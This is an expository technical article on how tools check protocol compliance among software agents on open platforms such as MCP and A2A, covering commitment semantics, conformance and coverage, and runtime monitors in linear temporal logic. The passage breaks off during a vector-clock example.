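# Tools that check whether agents comply and what protocols produce on open agent platforms

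## Open agent platforms and what a checking tool can see

An open agent platform lets software agents built by different parties join and leave, and its operator does not control their design. A software agent is a program that acts with some independence on behalf of a person or an organisation. For example, it may bid in an auction, order stock, or do a job for another agent and return the result. The operator publishes a protocol, which is a set of rules for which messages each role may or must send, and when. Checking tools try to determine whether agents follow these rules, and how much a tool can determine depends mostly on what it can observe.

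Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a system of several agents open if outsiders do not know the members' internal architecture, the members do not necessarily share a notion of what is good for the system as a whole, and nobody can predict in advance how they will behave and interact. Other authors often define openness by free entry and exit, which Artikis and Pitt leave out. For checking, the members' hidden architecture matters more than free entry and exit. A consortium of ten rival companies, each running a private agent, has nearly all the same difficulties even if no other company ever joins.

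An agent can break the rules without ill will. Chopra and Singh (2006), in *Producing Compliant Interactions*, consider agents that deviate from a published protocol because of their own internal policies. For instance, a merchant's agent might hold back every shipment to a new customer until the money arrives, even though the protocol requires delivery first. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* argues that in open settings such as the Internet, a protocol for working together is pointless if nobody can rigorously verify compliance.

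### From an auction server to MCP and A2A

The University of Michigan's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory ran an early platform of this kind, the Michigan Internet AuctionBot, in the late 1990s. People could use it through web pages, and programs could use it through an interface that the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's described in *An API for Internet Auctions* (1998). The interface was a set of message formats. A client program opened a connection to the server, sent a line of text naming an operation and its parameters, and read a line of text back. It could create an auction, place a bid, get a price quote or learn that an auction had cleared. Developers could write the client in any language on any machine. The University of Michigan's *Lab sponsors competition for e-commerce robots* announced the laboratory's contest for trading agents. The organisers expected entries from hobby programmers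 and talented pre-college students, and offered simple "dummy" agents to download and improve.

Every bid in AuctionBot went through one server, so the operator had a full record of the bidding. The operator could not see the programs behind the bids and had only a weak check on who sent them, because messages travelled as plain text and the login prevented accidents but offered little protection against a determined attacker. AuctionBot handled price negotiation but not payment, so the server's record would not have shown whether a winning bidder paid.

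Agents linked by today's standards need no such central server. Many of them run on large language models and connect through two protocols that *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes as the de facto interoperability layer for such agents. One of these, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The client, on the agent's side, sends a request that names a method and supplies arguments, such as a call to a search tool with a search term, and the server that hosts the tool returns the result. A revision that the Model Context Protocol project (2026) released on July 28 made these exchanges stateless. It removed the opening handshake and the session, and each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of client capabilities. A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue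 a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument.

The revision makes some checks easier and others harder. The names of the method and the tool are now in the request's headers, so a server in the path of the traffic can identify which tool an agent is calling without opening the message body. The arguments are still in the body, so a checker that reads only headers can detect that an agent is placing an order, but not for how much. Without a session number, the checker also has to infer which requests belong to the same purchase, perhaps by following a handle from call to call.

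The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developers' guide to the version frozen in March 2026, reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card is a file that identifies the agent and lists its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The file is normally at a fixed address on the agent's web domain. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, and an artifact is what the task produces.

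The card is the provider's own description of its agent. Outsiders can easily test parts of it. For example, if the card does not list push notifications, the agent must return a particular error when anyone tries to use them. The skills are harder to test because they are largely free text, and a false description looks just like a true one. Version 1.0 also has signed cards, which make it harder to impersonate another agent, but a signature does not show that the agent has the skills listed.

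An agent that receives a message may reply immediately with another message or open a task. Ghumare counts nine task states, one of which is a placeholder. A task is *submitted* or *working* while the agent is busy, and *input-required* or *auth-required* while the agent waits for something from the client. It ends as *completed*, *failed*, *canceled* or *rejected*, and any further message to it produces an error. The client sees the card, the task's identifier and these states, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. A merchant's agent might call a dozen MCP tools during one task, and none of those calls would appear in the A2A exchange.

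For *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same small team of agents on each standard. The team turned a written description into a software model, and two supervising agents sent faulty drafts back for another attempt. A2A provided tasks and task states, but its implementation was considerably more complex. On MCP, the developers had to write conversation handling and task tracking into the application. A tool monitoring A2A traffic can therefore read a task's stage from published states, whereas on MCP it needs information about how the particular application tracks progress.

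Neither MCP nor A2A contains rules for a sale. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) observes that MCP covers what an agent can do rather than how agents should interact. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses A2A to carry negotiation in its design, but acknowledges that the A2A specification does not define negotiation as such. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine such protocols and lists policy enforcement among the open research gaps. Checking a sale therefore requires a further protocol on top of these standards.

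### A purchase and its trace

Purchase is a classic example of a protocol, as Chopra and Singh (2006) note in *Contextualizing Commitment Protocols*. A small version has two roles, customer and merchant, and these rules:

- The customer opens with a *request* for an item.
- The merchant answers with an *offer*, which names the item and a price.
- The customer replies with *accept* or *reject*. A *reject* ends the purchase.
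- After an *accept*, the merchant must send *goods* and the customer must send *payment* of the offered price. The rules leave open which comes first.

Real shops need more than this; Chopra and Singh mention payment reminders and the return of goods for a refund.

A trace is the recorded sequence of messages and actions in one execution. A complete trace of this protocol might look as follows.

| Step | Day | Sender | Receiver | Message | Content |
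|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Customer | Merchant | *request* | order 17, one tent |
| 2 | 1 | Merchant | Customer | *offer* | order 17, one tent, 120 euros |
| 3 | 1 | Customer | Merchant | *accept* | order 17 |
| 4 | 3 | Merchant | Customer | *goods* | order 17, one tent |
| 5 | 4 | Customer | Merchant | *payment* | order 17, 120 euros |

In short form this is ⟨*request*, *offer*, *accept*, *goods*, *payment*⟩. The sequence ⟨*request*, *offer*, *reject*⟩ is complete as well.

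A2A can carry the purchase as a single task. The *request* opens the task, the merchant's agent sets it to *input-required* when it sends the *offer*, and the customer's *accept* resumes the work. After delivery, the merchant's agent has to return the task to *input-required* and wait for the *payment*, because a message to a completed task would produce an error. If the merchant's agent instead ships a tent at once without making an offer and marks the task as completed, the merchant has broken the purchase protocol. A checker that tests only A2A's rules finds nothing wrong, because A2A allows a task to go from *working* to *completed*.

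Even a checker that knows the purchase rules can examine only the record. Artikis and Pitt distinguish brute facts, such as possessing an object, from institutional facts, such as owning it. Under an institution's rules, sending certain words can count as making an offer, so the message itself creates the institutional fact. Step 3 creates a fact in this way, because the customer has agreed to buy once the *accept* is on record. Step 4 reports a brute fact, and the trace would look the same if the parcel contained the wrong item.

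### What a checker needs to know

Guerin and Pitt (2003) wrote *Verification and Compliance Testing* with electronic markets in mind, where agents might take responsibility for legally binding contracts. In their framework, which kinds of verification are possible depends on how the communication language defines the meaning of its messages and on which information is available: the agents' internals, their observable behaviour, and the normative specification, which sets out what the agents ought to do.

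A tool needs a specification of the rules to check anything. If it can also see an agent's internals, it can check conformance, which means that no possible execution of the agent breaks the rules. If it can see the agent's observable behaviour instead, it can check compliance, which means that the agent didn't break the rules in the recorded executions. With the specification alone, it can still check the rules themselves, for instance whether an accepted offer leads to both delivery and payment if everyone obeys. A platform that adopts only A2A has no specification for sales, so a tool can't check sales there, however much code and traffic it has.

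Some definitions of what a message means make violations impossible to observe. KQML, an agent language of the early 1990s, and its successor FIPA ACL used message types such as *ask* and *tell*, which they defined by the agents' beliefs and intentions. To *tell* something, for example, was to try to make the receiver believe it. Predoaia and colleagues report the standard criticism that these internal states are hidden when the agents are autonomous and differ in design. Many later approaches instead define a message by its public effect. For example, an *accept* from a customer's agent creates an obligation to pay, whatever that agent privately intends.

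The same problem can arise in the rules. Artikis and Pitt review an early formalism of "social laws", in which a law consists of pairs (*a*, *φ*), each meaning that an agent may not perform action *a* in a state where condition *φ* holds. They point out that a law can be verified only if *φ* does not refer to mental states. For example, anyone with the trace can evaluate the condition of a law against sending *goods* while no *accept* is on record. A law against making an *offer* that the merchant does not intend to honour has the same form, but nobody outside the merchant's agent can tell whether its condition holds.

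Four parties around a platform hold different parts of this information, and each can check different things.

| Party | What it normally has | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform operator | The specification; messages that pass through its own servers | Whether the recorded purchases followed the rules | Agents' code, unless admission requires it; anything that happens off the platform |
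| Agent developer | The specification; the code and test runs of its own agent | Whether its own agent could ever break the rules | Other parties' agents |
| Protocol designer | The specification | What the rules can lead to if agents follow them | Whether any actual agent does follow them |
| Participating agent | The specification; messages it has sent or received | Whether its partner kept to the rules in their shared purchase | The partner's code; the partner's dealings with others |

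The operator's row depends on how the operator has built the platform. AuctionBot received every bid because it ran the auctions. A2A agents can call each other directly at the addresses on their cards, so an operator that wants a record has to route the traffic through its own server or collect logs from the participants, who could alter them. The combined record gives the operator a view that no single participant has. If a merchant sells its last tent to two customers, each may see a regular purchase up to the *accept*, and only someone who holds both traces can notice the double sale before a delivery fails.

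The developer can inspect an agent most closely but also has the most to gain from a favourable report on it. Other parties cannot repeat a check on code they have never seen, so they need either the code or evidence about it that they can test without trusting the developer.

### Three jobs and two kinds of property

Checking tools fall into three groups. Tools that watch messages compare a trace of those messages with the specification. They work on agents of any design, but their findings cover only the executions they have observed. Tools that check code examine the agent's program and can reach conclusions about executions that have not happened yet, provided the agent runs the same code. Tools that check outcomes need no actual agents. They combine the protocol with assumptions about what the participants can do or want, and work out how it can end, for example with goods delivered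 but not paid for, or with a price that one bidder could manipulate.

What these tools can determine also depends on the requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the merchant never sends *goods* before the customer has accepted. The trace ⟨*request*, *offer*, *goods*⟩ violates this property, and no later message can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the merchant eventually sends *goods* after every *accept*. The trace ⟨*request*, *offer*, *accept*⟩ does not violate this property, even after a month, because the goods may still come.

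Formally, a property *P* is the set of all executions, including infinite ones, that satisfy a requirement. *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has a finite beginning with no continuation in *P*. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in *P*. A tool that watches messages has only observed a finite beginning at any point, so it can detect breaches of safety but not of liveness. A tool that has the agent's code can sometimes detect breaches of liveness too, for instance by finding a loop in which the merchant's agent waits forever and never ships.

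Platforms can avoid part of the problem by setting deadlines. "The merchant sends *goods* within five days of the *accept*" is a safety property, since a trace with reliable dates shows the violation on the sixth day. It is also stricter than the original rule, because a merchant who ships on day six now breaks it.

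## What it means for an agent to follow a protocol

An agent's private policies can make it deviate from the published protocol in many ways. For example, a customer's agent may pay only after delivery or send a reminder when a parcel is late. Chopra and Singh point out that a protocol listing every acceptable variation would be too unwieldy to use. A checker therefore needs some way to distinguish harmless deviations, such as a reminder, from violations, such as an unpaid bill.

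Chopra and Singh define two properties besides compliance, which concerns single executions, and conformance, which concerns an agent's whole design. An agent *covers* a protocol if it can take every path the protocol offers. This matters for roles with duties, such as a tax official who must be able to report any discrepancies found in a filing. Two agents are *interoperable* if they can complete the protocol together without getting stuck.

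### Commitments in a purchase

Chopra and Singh judge whether a deviation matters by its effect on commitments. A commitment is an obligation of one agent to another that is created by a message and visible to observers. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, write it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent holds. The commitment becomes unconditional once the antecedent comes true and ends once the consequent comes true.

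In the tent purchase, the *offer* creates C(merchant, customer, payment, goods) and the *accept* creates C(customer, merchant, goods, payment). The record of commitments then changes as follows.

| After this message | The merchant owes | The customer owes |
|---|---|---|
| *request* | nothing | nothing |
| *offer* | the tent, if the customer pays 120 euros | nothing |
| *accept* | the tent, if the customer pays 120 euros | 120 euros, if the merchant delivers the tent |
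| *goods* | nothing | 120 euros |
| *payment* | nothing | nothing |

After the *accept*, each side is committed to perform only if the other does. This is weaker than requiring both to perform, because neither breaks a commitment if both send nothing.

Other messages can change the record. A merchant can release the customer from paying, which ends the debt although no money has moved. A debtor can delegate a commitment to someone else, and a creditor can assign the benefit of a commitment to someone else. The parties can also agree on compensation in advance, such as a discount on the next purchase if a paid-for item does not arrive. A checker has to follow all of these messages. If it misses a release, for example, it will report a debt that no longer exists.

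### Conformance and coverage

Chopra and Singh model both the protocol and the agent as transition systems, which are graphs with states as nodes and messages as edges. A run is a sequence of states from the initial state to a final one. The small purchase protocol has three runs. In the first, the customer rejects the offer. In the second, the goods come before the payment, and in the third, the payment comes before the goods.

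Two states are similar if the same commitments hold in them. A run *τ* *subsumes* a run *τ′* if *τ* contains states similar to all the states of *τ′*, in the same order. There may be extra states in between. The *closure* of a protocol *P*, here cl(*P*), is the set of all runs that subsume at least one run of *P*. (The printed definition has "for all" instead of "at least one", but that would exclude even a customer that follows its role exactly.) If R(*P*) is the set of the protocol's runs and R(*α*) the set of the agent's runs, then:

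- Agent *α* conforms to *P* if R(*α*) ⊆ cl(*P*).
- Agent *α* covers *P* if, for every run *τ* in R(*P*), some run in R(*α*) subsumes *τ*.

A customer that pays only after delivery conforms, because all of its runs belong to the protocol. But it does not cover the protocol, because it drops the run in which the customer has paid and the merchant still owes the tent unconditionally, and none of its remaining runs contain such a state.

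A customer might also send a reminder after the *accept*. The reminder adds a state to the run but leaves the commitments unchanged, so the longer run subsumes the ordinary one. This customer both conforms and covers, even if it sends a reminder every time and the ordinary run never occurs. A checker that compared message sequences would flag both the unlisted message and the missing run.

The customer that never pays stops after the *goods*, still owing 120 euros. After the *offer*, every run of the small protocol eventually returns to a state without commitments. This customer's run never does, so the customer neither conforms to the protocol nor covers it.

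The last example customer asks for warranty information after the tent arrives and pays only after the merchant answers. Its debt stays recorded while it waits, so the extra states change nothing and the run still subsumes the ordinary one. The customer therefore conforms to the protocol. It also covers the protocol, because it keeps the ordinary runs for purchases in which it has no question.

However, the formula for conformance can accept a customer who buys something and never pays. Chopra and Singh's own version of the protocol includes a run in which the merchant replies that it has nothing to offer, so no commitment arises. Subsumption does not require two runs to end alike. Suppose a customer sends an idle greeting, then buys a tent and never pays. The customer passes through three states without commitments before the offer arrives, and those are enough to match the whole "nothing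 to offer" run, so the customer conforms under the definition. A tool that implements the definition should also require that no run ends with an unsatisfied commitment, which is the informal test Chopra and Singh apply to their examples.

### How conformant agents get stuck

To find out whether two agents are interoperable, Chopra and Singh combine their transition systems into a single one, whose states are pairs of the agents' states. They discard paths that could never happen, such as those in which an agent receives a message before anyone has sent it. The agents are interoperable if none of the remaining paths contains

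- a deadlock, in which each agent waits for a message that the other would send only later,
- a block, in which an agent waits for a message that never comes, or
- a reversal, in which an agent expects two messages in the opposite order from the one in which its partner sends them.

Suppose the customer that pays only after delivery meets a merchant that ships only after payment. Both conform to the protocol, and the purchase runs normally up to the *accept*. Then each waits for the other, so the purchase never ends. A monitor that looks for broken commitments detects nothing, because neither agent owes anything outright.

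The customer with the warranty question fares worse if the merchant doesn't recognize warranty inquiries. The merchant will ignore the message, as agents commonly do with messages outside their vocabulary, and the customer, who has the tent and owes 120 euros, will wait indefinitely for an answer. Although the customer's design conforms, the execution isn't compliant. Chopra and Singh accept this result. They think calling such an agent nonconformant would be too restrictive, because the developers or the agents can detect the mismatch beforehand and negotiate about it. They add that under two rival definitions, which tie conformance more closely to interoperability, even the customer with the reminders would be nonconformant.

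A customer and a merchant fail the test even when both follow their roles exactly. The protocol doesn't specify whether the goods or the payment comes first, and neither agent can settle that alone. Chopra and Singh regard such a protocol as incomplete, so the agents or their designers have to agree on the rest. If the designer deletes the run in which payment comes first, the problem disappears.

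Eight merchants checked against the corrected protocol show every combination of conformance, coverage and interoperability. A merchant that sometimes sends out free goods does not conform, yet it works with an ordinary customer. A merchant that insists on feedback before completing a sale has both conformance and coverage, but gets stuck. Certifying that two agents conform therefore does not show whether they can complete a purchase together.

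Chopra and Singh define the interoperability test only for two agents, with finite runs in which no message occurs twice. The test needs both agents' designs, but on an open platform a developer normally has only one. In *Agent Communication*, they propose that vendors publish a description of the role their agent can play and keep its internals private. A prospective partner could then run the test on the descriptions, but would have to trust that the agent matches its description.

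### Wooldridge's problem

All of these definitions depend on prior agreement about what each message does. KQML and FIPA ACL defined this in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) argued that nobody could check whether an agent conformed to such a standard.

1. The standard defines a message by a condition on the sender. For example, an agent may send *inform φ* only if it believes *φ*.
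2. This condition is a specification for the sender's program. To verify conformance is therefore to verify a program: one has to prove that the condition holds whenever the program sends the message.
3. The standard states the condition in a logic of beliefs, intentions and similar mental states.
4. Nobody knows how to attribute mental states of this kind to an arbitrary program.
5. So nobody can verify that the program satisfies the condition.

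Checking that a message has the right form is trivial, and all the difficulty is in the fourth step. A developer may have built an agent around a data structure named "beliefs", but most programs have no such structure, and the standard was meant for all of them.

FIPA ACL, a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, contains definitions of this kind. FIPA (2002) requires any agent that uses a message type to follow that type's definition. To accept a proposal, the sender informs the receiver that it intends the receiver to perform an action once some condition holds. The sender must believe that it has this intention, and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on whether it does. A customer that repeats its *accept* for the record, knowing that the merchant has read the first one, would break the definition, and nobody outside the customer's agent could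 tell. The definition also doesn't require the customer to pay.

FIPA (2000) acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, and put such cases outside the specification's scope. In a market of competing companies, these are among the cases a checker would most need to handle.

Even a solution to the fourth step might not help a customer much. In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh imagine a merchant who says a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, but it doesn't. The merchant may have lied, made an honest mistake, or been unsure and wanted the sale. The customer could find out which only by auditing the merchant's databases, and would still be without the shipment.

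### Knowledge in the program, or commitments in public

Wooldridge kept the sender's state in the definition but replaced belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. A program's local state consists of the point it has reached in its code and the values of its variables. The system's state consists of the local states of all its programs. A program *knows* *φ* if *φ* holds in every state of the system in which the program has the same local state. For example, if the merchant's program has a variable *stock* with the value 3, it knows that *stock* is greater than zero. It does not know whether the customer's program has enough money, because that can vary while the merchant's local state stays the same.

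In Wooldridge's small language, an agent may send *inform φ* only if it knows *φ*, and may ask whether *φ* is true only if it knows neither *φ* nor its opposite. Two other messages commit the sender to perform an action before some condition becomes true, or to refrain from the action until then. Wooldridge showed how to translate a program into logical formulas and prove from them that every message satisfies its condition. He applied the method to an eight-line program with one variable and described the proof as straightforward but somewhat lengthy.

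The method is hard to apply because the checker needs the program text and a proof for each program, and competing companies will rarely hand over the text. Proofs about agents' code are therefore useful mainly to a developer or to a platform that demands code at admission. Wooldridge also assumed that a sender stops and waits until the receiver has taken the message, but an A2A agent with a long-running task doesn't work that way. Knowledge is also a stricter condition than belief, since nobody can know something false. A merchant that depends on a courier can believe that the tent will arrive on Wednesday, but it cannot know this if the courier might fail.

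Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* defines a message's meaning by the commitment it creates, rather than by the sender's program. An agent that sends *inform p* commits to the receiver that *p* is true, and one that sends *promise p* commits to bringing *p* about. Singh compares this to an auction, where a raised hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid. An observer who has the messages and their published meanings can keep a record of the agents' commitments without access to their code.

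Singh still gave sincerity a role. In his scheme, *inform p* creates three commitments: that *p* is true, that the sender believes *p*, and that the sender has reason to know *p*. An observer can test the commitment to truth by checking the facts. The commitment about belief is far harder to test, and Singh concedes that observers cannot use it in an open environment. The sender owes the commitment to have good reason to the group in which the agents operate, and checking it requires an authority that can rule on the group's conventions.

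A platform that adopts commitments therefore has to supply such an authority. It also has to write down what each message commits its sender to, and the same word can mean different things in different businesses. As Chopra and Singh note, a shop that quotes a price offers to sell at it, whereas a broker who quotes a share price only reports the last trade. The platform gives up any check on whether agents mean what they say. For a marketplace this trade-off is mostly worthwhile, since the customer wants the tent and cares little whether the merchant is sincere. Researchers from several rival schools later agreed to treat the formal meaning of messages as the basis for both flexible interaction and compliance checking (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013).

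### Message order or commitments

Many protocols in practice specify only which message may follow which, without defining commitments. A tool can therefore check compliance easily by stepping through a diagram of permitted sequences and reporting the first message that does not fit.

Checking messages against a diagram also flags messages that nobody objects to. Suppose a protocol puts *goods* before *payment*. In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh describe a customer who pays first, perhaps to claim the expense in the current tax year. The merchant has good reason to welcome the early payment, but the diagram makes it a violation. The designer can add a path for early payment and for each other sensible variation, but as the paths accumulate, the diagram becomes hard to maintain and every agent becomes harder to build.

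A diagram can also allow too much. In one of their examples, the diagram lets a seller send an updated offer after the buyer has accepted. A tool that checks only the order of messages will accept the updated offer. A record of commitments shows that the seller has cancelled a commitment to sell at the old price and created one to sell at a higher price, which the buyer may well regard as a breach.

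Commitments have their own weakness, which is that they may set no deadline. In Singh's formal definition, a promise commits the sender to making something true *eventually* (a liveness property), so a customer that has kept the tent for a year without paying has not yet broken the commitment. A diagram of message order doesn't solve this, because it shows only an unfinished purchase and no forbidden message. A usable commitment needs a deadline, such as payment within 30 days of delivery. Wooldridge's message that commits an agent to act before some condition becomes true has the same form, with the end of the thirtieth day as the condition.

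The designer must also choose which event starts a time limit. A limit of 30 days from delivery never starts if two agents are each waiting for the other to act, because delivery never happens. A limit of five days from the *accept* for sending the goods would end the deadlock, but it would also change the bargain by requiring the merchant to ship before being paid. If observers receive messages in different orders, they need further bookkeeping, such as vector clocks, to agree on which commitments are outstanding.

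Chopra and Singh claim that they have not found one compelling natural case in which the meaning of a protocol with commitments requires ordering, apart from arbitrary conventions of a trade. They concede that some operational rules are essential so that each party has the information it needs in time. For instance, a customer cannot pay the offered price before it has seen the offer. Their own deadlock from 2006 suggests a further exception, since two well-behaved agents can wait forever if neither an ordering rule nor a deadline settles who goes first. A platform would do well to fix the order at such points and leave the rest to commitments.

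### Promises in natural language

MCP and A2A define the form of messages in detail but leave most of their meaning open. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 agent protocols, mainly by reading their specifications, and judged how fully each supports nine features. Three of these concern meaning: whether agents can ask for clarification, maintain a shared context, and verify that an action does what the sender intended. MCP scored well on the form of messages but had little or no explicit support for any of the three. A2A supported clarification and shared context, and partially supported verification.

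An MCP server describes each tool with an input schema. Suppose a merchant offers a tool called *place_order*, with fields for an item and a quantity. The server can use the schema to reject an order that gives the quantity of tents as "several" instead of a number. But the schema does not establish whether calling the tool obliges the customer to pay or only reserves a tent until the evening. The tool's description may explain this in plain English, but then two agents have to interpret it the same way.

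A2A gives agents more room to sort out such problems. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one agent asks another to book a flight to Springfield. A2A lets the second agent ask which Springfield before it books anything, but the agent could also just guess, and whether it notices the ambiguity depends on the agent.

Now suppose that the merchant's agent sends the customer this text in an A2A message: "Your tent is on its way and will be with you soon. Satisfaction guaranteed." The message has the correct form, so a checker for A2A will accept it. But there may be no parcel. "Soon" sets no date after which the merchant would be late, and "satisfaction guaranteed" might promise a refund or nothing at all. In Singh's scheme the type of each message is explicit, so an observer can tell a statement from a promise. Here the observer has to work that out from the wording, and a checker that uses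 a language model to do so may interpret the text differently from the customer.

Something similar happened to KQML. According to Chopra and Singh, its designers gave developers too little guidance on which message type to use, and many developers sent everything as *tell* and put the real meaning in the content in their own way. As a result, agents from different teams had great difficulty understanding each other. Language models can handle unfamiliar content far better than those agents could, but settling a dispute over an unpaid bill still requires messages with a fixed meaning.

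A2A messages can carry structured data alongside text, and a platform could rule that only an entry in the structured data creates a commitment. Each entry would have fields for the debtor, the creditor, the condition, the thing owed and the deadline. Agents could still haggle in ordinary language, but the platform would need a rule for contradictions, for example when the amount is 100 euros in the text and 120 in the structured data.

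Structured data can be false too. In the commitment protocol in *Agent Communication*, the merchant sends a delivery message to declare that the customer has the item. If the merchant's agent sends *goods* on day 3 but no parcel has left the warehouse, the checker will still record that the merchant has kept its commitment and that the customer owes 120 euros. Correcting the record requires evidence from outside the exchange, such as the carrier's tracking data.

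## Monitoring the messages agents exchange

Once a platform has defined what each message commits its sender to, it can turn its rules into monitors. A monitor reads a trace and reports whether the rule is satisfied, violated or undecided. Computer scientists call this runtime verification. It takes far less computation than model checking because a monitor examines only the executions that happen, rather than every execution the agents could produce.

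### From a rule to a state machine

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines the three verdicts for a monitor that has read a finite trace *u*. The verdict is *satisfied* if every continuation of *u* satisfies the rule, *violated* if no continuation does, and *undecided* if some do and some don't. So no later message can change a verdict of *satisfied* or *violated*.

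The rules are in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. It uses □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". For order 17, a platform might require that the customer pays at some point if the merchant sends the goods:

□¬*goods* ∨ ◇*payment*

A program can build a monitor by rewriting this formula after each message so that it describes only what the rest of the trace must satisfy, a technique called formula progression. A *request*, *offer* or *accept* leaves the formula unchanged. The *goods* message makes the left half false, so only ◇*payment* remains. A *payment* makes the whole formula true, whatever follows. Each distinct formula becomes a state of the monitor, and each message that changes one formula into another becomes a transition.

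A deadline of 30 days after delivery adds a clock and one more state. The monitor then works as follows.

| State | Verdict | Next state after *goods* | Next state after *payment* | Next state when the 30 days run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing due | Undecided | Payment due | Paid | (no clock running) |
| Payment due | Undecided | Payment due | Paid | Overdue |
| Paid | Satisfied | Paid | Paid | Paid |
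| Overdue | Violated | Overdue | Overdue | Overdue |

The monitor for the rule without a deadline has no clock and no overdue state. Suppose the tent arrives on day 3 and the customer does not pay.

| Day | What the monitor reads | Verdict without a deadline | Verdict with the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *request* | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1 | *offer* | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1 | *accept* | Undecided | Undecided |
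| 3 | *goods* | Undecided | Undecided |
| 33 | End of the day, no message | Undecided | Violated |
| 400 | Still no message | Undecided | Violated |

If the customer pays on day 401 after all, the monitor without a deadline switches to *satisfied* and the other one stays at *violated*.

No message triggers the verdict on day 33, so the monitor needs a timer that runs it at the deadline. Without one, it would detect the missing payment only when another message about the order arrived. Each order also needs its own copy of the monitor, so that a payment for order 18 does not count as payment for order 17. Bauer and colleagues extended their construction to rules with time limits, but the timed version is considerably more complicated, partly because such rules can refer to the time until some future event.

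These monitors are usually small. When Bauer and colleagues translated a collection of real-world specifications, almost all the resulting machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions. In formula progression, the remainders can grow, exponentially in the worst case, but simplifying the formula after every step prevents this in most practical cases. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that progression gives exactly the three verdicts above, provided the program recognises every remainder that has become certainly true or impossible to satisfy.

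### Rules that never get a verdict

Some rules allow only one of the two final verdicts, and some allow neither.

| Rule | Can the monitor report *satisfied*? | Can it report *violated*? |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant does not send the goods for order 17 before the *accept* | Yes, at the *accept* | Yes |
| The merchant never sends advertising | No | Yes |
| The customer pays for order 17 at some point | Yes | No |
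| The customer eventually pays for every delivery, now and in future | No | No |

The last rule has the standard form of a request that someone must eventually acknowledge. Amjad and colleagues show why no monitor can decide it. After any finite trace, the merchant might go on delivering forever without the customer ever paying again, which would violate the rule, or the customer might pay for everything from then on, which would satisfy it. The verdict is therefore always *undecided*. A monitor can never return *violated* for a liveness property, and it cannot return *satisfied* either if the property combines "always" with "eventually" in this way.

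A rule can also become impossible to decide partway through an exchange. Suppose a customer must either pay a deposit in its first message or eventually pay for every delivery. A deposit in the first message satisfies the rule. After any other first message, only the second condition remains, which the monitor can never decide, so the platform has no reason to keep the monitor running. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "good" or "bad" if it settles a rule, and "ugly" if no final verdict can be reached from it.

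In *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) argue that monitors can partly check such rules, which developers usually discard. A classic theorem, which Amjad and colleagues prove anew, helps because it shows that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, if a customer must eventually pay for every delivery and must never pay less than the offered price, a monitor can catch an underpayment but can never establish that a bill will stay unpaid.

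The monitor can also give a provisional verdict, as if the trace ended now. The obligation to pay for the tent would count as presumably violated until the money arrives, which gives the platform a list of open debts. But the verdict depends on when someone checks. A regular customer who always pays a week after delivery would be presumably in breach during that week and presumably compliant the rest of the time.

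### Checking from one agent's own messages

So far the monitor has had a single ordered trace. Agents that call each other directly don't produce one, because each agent sees only its own messages and their clocks may disagree. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (Venkatraman and Singh, 1999) presents a method for this situation that lets any participant check its partners using only the messages it has sent or received.

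The method orders messages with vector clocks. In a system of three agents, each agent keeps a list of three counters, one per agent, which starts at [0,0,0]. An agent adds one to its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message, and it attaches the whole list to each message it sends as a timestamp. The receiver keeps the larger of the incoming value and its own for each counter. One timestamp is earlier than another if none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller. If each timestamp is larger than the other in at least one counter, neither message could have influenced the other.

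Their example is a fish market. An auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and bidders answer *Yes* or *No*. If only one bidder says *Yes*, that bidder wins the fish. The auctioneer lowers the price if nobody says *Yes* and raises it if several bidders do. In the run below, the counters belong to the auctioneer A and the bidders B1 and B2, in that order.

| Message | Timestamp when sent | Receiver's clock on arrival |
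|---|---|---|
| A to B1: "50" | [1,0,0] | [1,1,0] |
| A to B2: "50" | [2,0,0] | [2,0,1] |
| B1 to A: "No" | [1,2,0] | [3,2,0] |
| B2 to A: "No" | [2,0,2] | [4,2,2] |
| A to B1: "40" | [5,2,2] | [5,3,2] |
| A to B2: "40" | [6,2,2] | [6,2,3] |
| B1 to A: "Yes" | [5,4,2] | [7,4,2] |

The auctioneer then delivers the fish and B1 pays. The timestamps show that the auctioneer had received both refusals before it lowered the price, since [1,2,0] and [2,0,2] are both earlier than [5,2,2]. They don't show which refusal came first, or whether B1's *Yes* came before the announcement of the lower price to B2.

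Each agent builds a local model, which is a graph of the messages it has sent or received, ordered by timestamp. B1's model is a single line: "50", "No", "40", "Yes". It doesn't include B2's answers, although B1 can tell from the timestamp [5,2,2] that B2 had already taken part in two events.

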